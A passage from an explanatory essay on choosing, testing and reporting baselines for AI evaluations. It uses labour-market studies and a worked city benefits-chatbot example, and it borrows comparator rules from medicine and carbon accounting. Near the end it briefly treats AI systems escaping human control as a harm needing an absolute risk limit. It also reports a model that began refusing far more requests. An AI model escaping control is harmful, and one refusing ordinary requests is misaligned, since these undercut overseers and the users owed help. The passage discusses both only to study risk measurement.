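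| Growth of both groups without AI | AI's effect on exposed jobs | AI's effect on less exposed jobs | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| +15% | −15 | −2 | −17 |
| +10% | −12 | 0 | −12 |
| −2% | −5 | +5 | 0 |

All three rows produce the same 19% gap. In the middle row, AI had no effect on the less exposed group and eliminated 12 jobs for every 100 young workers. In the bottom row, it moved five people from one group to the other and eliminated no jobs. The payroll data can't show which row is closest to the truth, because they contain no young workers unaffected by AI. The true total could be higher or lower than the middle row's figure, so that figure is not a cautious estimate.

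Comparisons between firms have the same weakness. If a firm that uses AI wins customers from a rival that doesn't, and hires ten people while the rival lays off ten, the firms end up 20 jobs apart although total employment hasn't changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise the related concern that young workers missing from their sample of large, established ADP clients may have found similar jobs at smaller or newer firms outside the sample.

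The problem also affects estimates of lost pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, applied difference-in-differences to 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found no detectable effect on employment, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations after 2023. Edlich and Slok calculate that 5.8 million workers therefore lose a total of $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each, and call this a conservative lower bound. But if half of the gap arose because AI raised pay in less exposed occupations, exposed workers would have lost only $14 billion a year, and the other workers' gains would offset some or all of that.

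Comparing whole places can capture movement between the groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted US states by how much people there use Claude. In the states with the most use, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% from its 2022 level, more than in any other group of states. This is a before-and-after change, and it matches the headline gap only by coincidence. Comparing young people's total employment in each group of states would count a would-be programmer who found other work nearby as employed. It would still miss people who moved to another state, and states with many Claude users probably also have more technology firms, whose hiring boomed and then slumped for reasons other than AI.

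## How to justify, test and report a baseline

AI developers have no shared rule for choosing a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes developers who compare new models with human performance, the world at an earlier date, their own previous model or competitors' models. Medicine and greenhouse-gas accounting have dealt with the same problem for longer. The seven steps in the table are a proposal that combines practices from both fields with recent guidance on AI evaluation. Nobody has tested whether the combination leads to better decisions.

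| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision and who makes it | Different decisions need different baselines |
| 2. Describe the alternative people would really use: who, with what tools, at what date | A comparison with something nobody would use doesn't show what the AI changes |
| 3. Give both sides the same time and effort, and count the same things | Otherwise part of the difference comes from the measurement |
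| 4. Keep one fixed reference point in every report | Small changes can add up unnoticed |
| 5. Give the level on each side, the difference and the ratio | Each can mislead on its own |
| 6. Repeat the analysis with another defensible baseline, and say whether the decision changes | Readers can see how much depends on the choice |
| 7. State who chose the baseline, when, and what they stood to gain | People can pick the baseline that gives the result they want |

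### The decision and the real alternative

Suppose a city is considering a chatbot that advises residents on benefits. A serious error means a resident misses money they are entitled to or has to repay money they should not have claimed.

| Source of advice | Serious errors | Chatbot minus this source | Chatbot divided by this source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 8% | – | – |
| City staff | 6% | +2 points | 1.33 |
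| Resident's own search | 15% | −7 points | 0.53 |
| No help | 30% | −22 points | 0.27 |

The head of the benefits office can replace the staff with the chatbot, offer it only to residents the staff have no time to help, or not buy it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises test designers to settle the purpose of a test first (in this case, to inform that choice), because the purpose affects every later decision, including how to score the results. The paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

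One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse measuring how well people use AI now with measuring how well they will use it after a few years of practice. A trial with first-time users measures only the first, which is not enough if the city plans to close its advice desk for good.

The decision also determines what to test. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), a project on comparing biological evaluations, distinguishes tests of a model, a configured system, its safeguards, and how AI access changes human performance. The city needs the last kind, because a resident can misunderstand a correct answer.

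For step 2, the city has to find out what residents would do without the chatbot. Suppose they make 10,000 enquiries a year, of which staff answer 8,000 and 2,000 go unanswered. For the enquiries staff answer, the baseline is the staff, and replacing them with the chatbot would cause 160 more serious errors a year (8% of 8,000 instead of 6%). For the unanswered enquiries, the baseline is no help, and the chatbot would prevent 440 errors (8% of 2,000 instead of 30%). If the chatbot answered everyone, the total would fall by 280, from 1,080 to 800.

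The result for any other mix depends on *s*, the share of users who would otherwise have seen an adviser:

change in the error rate = 2*s* − 22(1 − *s*) percentage points

This is zero when *s* is 11/12, or about 92%, so the chatbot lowers the total as long as more than one user in 12 would otherwise get no help. But the total does not show who gains and who loses. The 160 extra errors would all fall on residents who currently get better advice.

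### Comparator rules in medicine and carbon accounting

Medical researchers choose between similar baselines. They can compare a drug with a placebo, which has no active ingredient, to learn whether the drug works at all, or with an active control, an existing treatment, to learn whether it is better or worse than what patients could otherwise have. If a serious illness already has an effective treatment, withholding it is usually unethical, so researchers use the active control. By the same logic, the city should compare a replacement for its staff with the staff, not with no help.

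Vollmer, Mateen and colleagues (2018), in *Machine learning and AI research for Patient Benefit*, applied this principle to medical AI. One of their 20 questions for such projects is whether researchers compared the AI with the best current technology and with other appropriate baselines. Kelly and colleagues, who wrote guidelines for AI trials in general, ask researchers to justify their choice between no tool, an alternative tool, standard practice and a "placebo interface". This has the same layout as the AI product, but the AI is switched off, which prevents researchers from crediting the AI with the benefits of a clearer screen.

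Even an active control can be too weak. A company can make its new drug look more effective by setting the older drug's dose too low, or gentler by setting it too high. The AI equivalent would be to compare the chatbot with advisers who have no access to residents' files. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) mentions that AI companies have compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. Those comparisons were of general ability, but the researchers worry that the same could happen in safety reports.

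In greenhouse-gas accounting, developers of climate projects have a financial incentive to set the baseline too high, because they earn credits for the gap between the baseline's emissions and the project's. If a project emits 40,000 tonnes, a baseline of 100,000 tonnes earns credits for 60,000, while a baseline of 70,000 earns half as many. The usual rules therefore require developers to list the realistic alternatives, including building the same project without the credits, because a wind farm that would have been built anyway saves no emissions.

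The city can apply the same test. If it had already budgeted for enough new advisers to serve the other 2,000 residents, the baseline for them would be 6% instead of 30%. There would then be 600 serious errors in total with an adviser for everyone, and giving everyone the chatbot would add 200.

### The same conditions on both sides

In the benefits case, a fair test would assign enquiries at random, so that the advisers don't get all the hard ones. The people who check for errors should not know where the advice came from. Kelly and colleagues recommend this kind of blinding, and the same scoring rules for both sides.

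The chatbot and staff error rates should also both include residents who give up, just as comparisons of energy use need the same boundary on both sides. Suppose the chatbot's 8% error rate covers only residents who finish a session, and one in ten gives up and gets no other help. If the error rate without help is 30%, the rate for everyone who started would be 10.2% (90% at 8% and 10% at 30%). The staff error rate would need the same adjustment for residents who leave the queue.

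STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers this step in the most detail. They wrote it for company reports on chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Many of its requirements for human baselines are also in the checklist by Wei and colleagues. Under STREAM, companies must include the baseline information in their own report, even if another organisation tested the people, and describe any differences between the human test and the AI's. If there is no human baseline, they must explain why and offer another way to interpret the score.

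For tests of dangerous skills, McCaslin and colleagues warn that if researchers don't enable the people they test to perform at their best, the human baseline will be too low and the report will overstate the model's risk. In the benefits case, badly prepared advisers would instead make the chatbot look safer. Anyone who finds an unfair comparison should therefore work out whether it overstates or understates the AI's risk before deciding how much it matters.

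Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, which came out later that year. In one of them, OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test where they had to pick one correct answer to each question. When the test's makers required the models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1, but the scores may have been equal because the easier format had reached its ceiling.

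STREAM covers automated question sets and gives only preliminary guidance on trials with people. It assesses how clearly a company reports a test, so a badly designed test can meet the standard if the company describes it fully.

### A fixed reference point

The city should keep comparing the chatbot with the 6% error rate its staff had before the change, as well as with whatever alternative exists at the time. If updates raised the chatbot's error rate from 8% to 9% and then to 10%, each comparison with the previous version would show a rise of one point, but the gap with staff would have doubled from two points to four.

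If the city plans to replace its advisers, it should first save a representative set of enquiries with the advisers' answers, because it can't collect them afterwards. It should then run each new version of the chatbot on the same enquiries. The city also needs to record which version it tests, because suppliers can change a model without announcing it. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a publicly available model had started to refuse far more requests under the same name. If that happens halfway through a trial, the early and late participants will have used different versions of the chatbot.

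A fixed baseline eventually becomes outdated. The United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism, which issued credits for climate projects in developing countries, limited how long a baseline could last. Most developers could choose either ten years without renewal, or seven years with an independent body checking the baseline before each renewal. Chatbots change faster than power stations, so the city might review its baseline every year. When it adopts a new one, it should publish that year's result against both the old and new baselines so that readers can still follow the trend.

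Tests of biological knowledge show why a company may need more than a fixed baseline. Leading models now outscore the experts on SecureBio's virology test, so a company can no longer use expert scores to show that such a model is below expert level. STREAM lets a company leave out the human baseline if weaker models have already far surpassed it. But comparing models only with other models can hide an accumulation of small increases, which McCaslin and colleagues call "ratcheting". They suggest asking a panel of experts which scores would be worrying. If the panel answers before the test, the company can't adjust the threshold to fit the result.

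### Levels, differences and margins

The chatbot's supplier could truthfully advertise a 73% cut in serious errors, from 30% to 8%, while the advisers' union could just as truthfully warn of a 33% increase, from 6% to 8%. If both also published the error rates and the percentage-point differences, residents could see that they were describing the same chatbot.

Both levels are estimates, and the closer they are, the larger the sample needed to tell them apart. The city would need about 2,500 enquiries on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 6% and 8% at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 50 on each side to detect the difference between 8% and 30%. A small pilot could therefore show that the chatbot is better than no help, but not whether it is worse than the staff.

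To judge small differences, medical researchers set a margin in advance and test whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than that margin. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply this method to AI in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They describe a government system for assessing companies' bids for contracts, in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers. On 200 invented bids, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent in 3.0% of cases, and human-AI pairs in 2.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new arrangement is no worse, because the result is within a threshold of 5%.

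That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The gap of 0.2 percentage points is less than one bid in 200. Lee and colleagues also compare the 5% threshold with the new arrangement's level of 2.8%, rather than with the difference of −0.2 points. A 5% limit on the level is fairly strict, but a 5-point margin above the human rate would let inconsistency rise from 3% to 8%. The measure also misses cases where two reviewers agree and are both wrong. Lee and colleagues chose it because tender scores have no known correct answers.

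The city also has to choose a margin before its trial. If the true error rates are 6% for the staff and 8% for the AI system, a margin of one percentage point over the staff's rate would rule out replacing them, whereas a margin of three points could allow it. The benefits office should justify the margin by what it gains in return for the extra errors, such as shorter waits or money for more complicated cases.

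### Trying another baseline

Some of the 2,000 residents who get no help from the city may look for the answer online. For them, 15% would be a defensible baseline instead of 30%. The table shows total serious errors per year under each assumption.

| Option | If the 2,000 would get no help | If the 2,000 would search |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1,080 | 780 |
| Chatbot for everyone | 800 | 800 |
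| Staff for the 8,000, chatbot for the 2,000 | 640 | 640 |

Giving everyone the chatbot prevents 280 errors under the first assumption and adds 20 under the second, so the case for replacing the staff depends on the baseline. Keeping the staff and giving the chatbot to the other 2,000 residents causes the fewest errors under both assumptions. The city can choose that option without knowing how many people would search, as long as it can afford both the staff and the chatbot.

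The second analysis should test whether the decision holds, not whether the estimate stays the same. Kelly and colleagues cite a large study in which independent researchers reanalysed social and behavioural science data using other reasonable methods. The reanalyses reached the same general conclusion as the original 74% of the time, but closely matched its estimate only 34% of the time.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, another of the three that Reed and colleagues checked, compared the model only with other Gemini models. The model scored somewhat higher than the others on every chemical and biological test, but this doesn't show whether its knowledge was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added expert scores and found the model ahead of experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. Their comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken the harder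 version of the virology test.

A second baseline helped settle whether the painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks. In a large trial, patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Vioxx's maker, Merck, argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial could not rule this out, because nobody in it took a placebo. A later trial with a placebo group found that Vioxx itself raised the risk, and Merck withdrew it in 2004. McCaslin and colleagues cite Vioxx as a warning for AI companies, because Merck had obscured worrying data about the drug for years.

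### Who chose the baseline

Everyone involved in the benefits case has a preferred baseline. The supplier gains if the city compares the chatbot with no help, and the advisers keep their jobs if the city compares it with them. The benefits office also has an interest, since it would save on salaries if the chatbot replaced advisers. These interests don't make a baseline wrong, but readers need to know about them to judge how hard to look for problems.

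Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to publish a dated plan before they collect data and to report any departure from it. They also want researchers to disclose who had authority over the design, the analysis and the decision to publish, as well as any support from a company whose product is being tested. That support includes free access to the model, which a city might not think of as funding.

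STREAM asks companies to state what result would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered that condition in advance. None of the three company reports that Reed and colleagues checked stated such a condition concretely. For the city, one sentence would be enough: "We will not replace staff if the chatbot's error rate is more than one percentage point above theirs." A company or city that writes this down before the trial can't quietly switch to an easier baseline afterwards.

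Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that small teams would find their 33 guidelines hard to follow. Most of the seven steps take less effort. The city could complete steps 1, 2 and 7 with a page of writing and a short survey of residents, and most of the work would be measuring error rates on both sides of the comparison.

### Signs of a poorly chosen baseline

A reader who did not run the study can look for five warning signs. Each sometimes has an innocent explanation, so finding one is only a reason to check further.

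| Sign | How to check | Example from the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| It is outdated | Compare the dates of the two measurements, and ask what tools have appeared in between | The 15% for searches dates from before search engines showed AI answers |
| Nobody would use it | Ask users what they would do without the AI, or look at what they did before | The supplier assumes no help, but most residents say they would search |
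| It is measured differently | Have the same people regrade a sample from both sides without knowing which is which | Staff errors come from complaints and chatbot errors from an audit |
| It changed between reports | Recalculate both reports with each baseline | Last year's report used staff and this year's uses searches |
| It was picked after the results | Compare the report with the dated plan, and ask for every baseline the researchers tried | The plan names staff, but the report mentions only people with no help |

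Measuring the chatbot and its baseline differently can reverse a finding. If residents complain about only half of the serious errors that staff make, a staff error rate of 6% based on complaints is really 12%, and the chatbot's 8% is an improvement. Changing the baseline between reports can also create a false trend. If the chatbot's error rate stays at 8% but it is compared with staff one year and with searches the next, it will appear to go from two points worse than the baseline to seven points better.

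### Harms that need an absolute limit

Some harms have no useful baseline, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that loss of control over AI is one of them. The marginal risk then equals the absolute risk, so calculating the marginal risk doesn't help decide how much risk to accept. Comparing one developer's system with another's doesn't help with that decision either, because it shows only which is worse.

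Other industries use absolute limits for their worst accidents. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight hour. That is about one failure in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

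An absolute limit stays the same when a competitor behaves worse or a new model is released. But a limit on each system does not cap the total risk. If 100 AI systems each had an independent chance of one in 10,000 per year of escaping control, the chance that at least one escaped would be about 1% per year. A regulator would have to tighten the limit as the number of systems grew, or set a single limit for all of them together.

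Showing that a system meets the limit is harder. If researchers run 1,000 tests and see no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Aircraft engineers can't test for a billion hours either, but they can estimate a system's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts. Nobody has comparable figures for the parts of a language model.

AI companies mostly set limits on what a model can do, as a substitute for limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that these capability thresholds often leave out the circumstances that turn an ability into harm, such as who is trying to misuse the model. Until risk can be estimated better, a stated limit on risk is still useful for loss of control, because the developer has to say how much risk would be too much. But a developer that can't show its risk is below the limit should not claim that it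 is.

The city could also set an absolute limit alongside the baseline, requiring the chatbot to cause no more than one eviction per 1,000 enquiries. Even where residents would otherwise get no help, the chatbot would still give 160 of the 2,000 residents seriously wrong advice each year. To show with 95% confidence that the chatbot meets the limit, the city would need to follow about 3,000 enquiries and find no such evictions.
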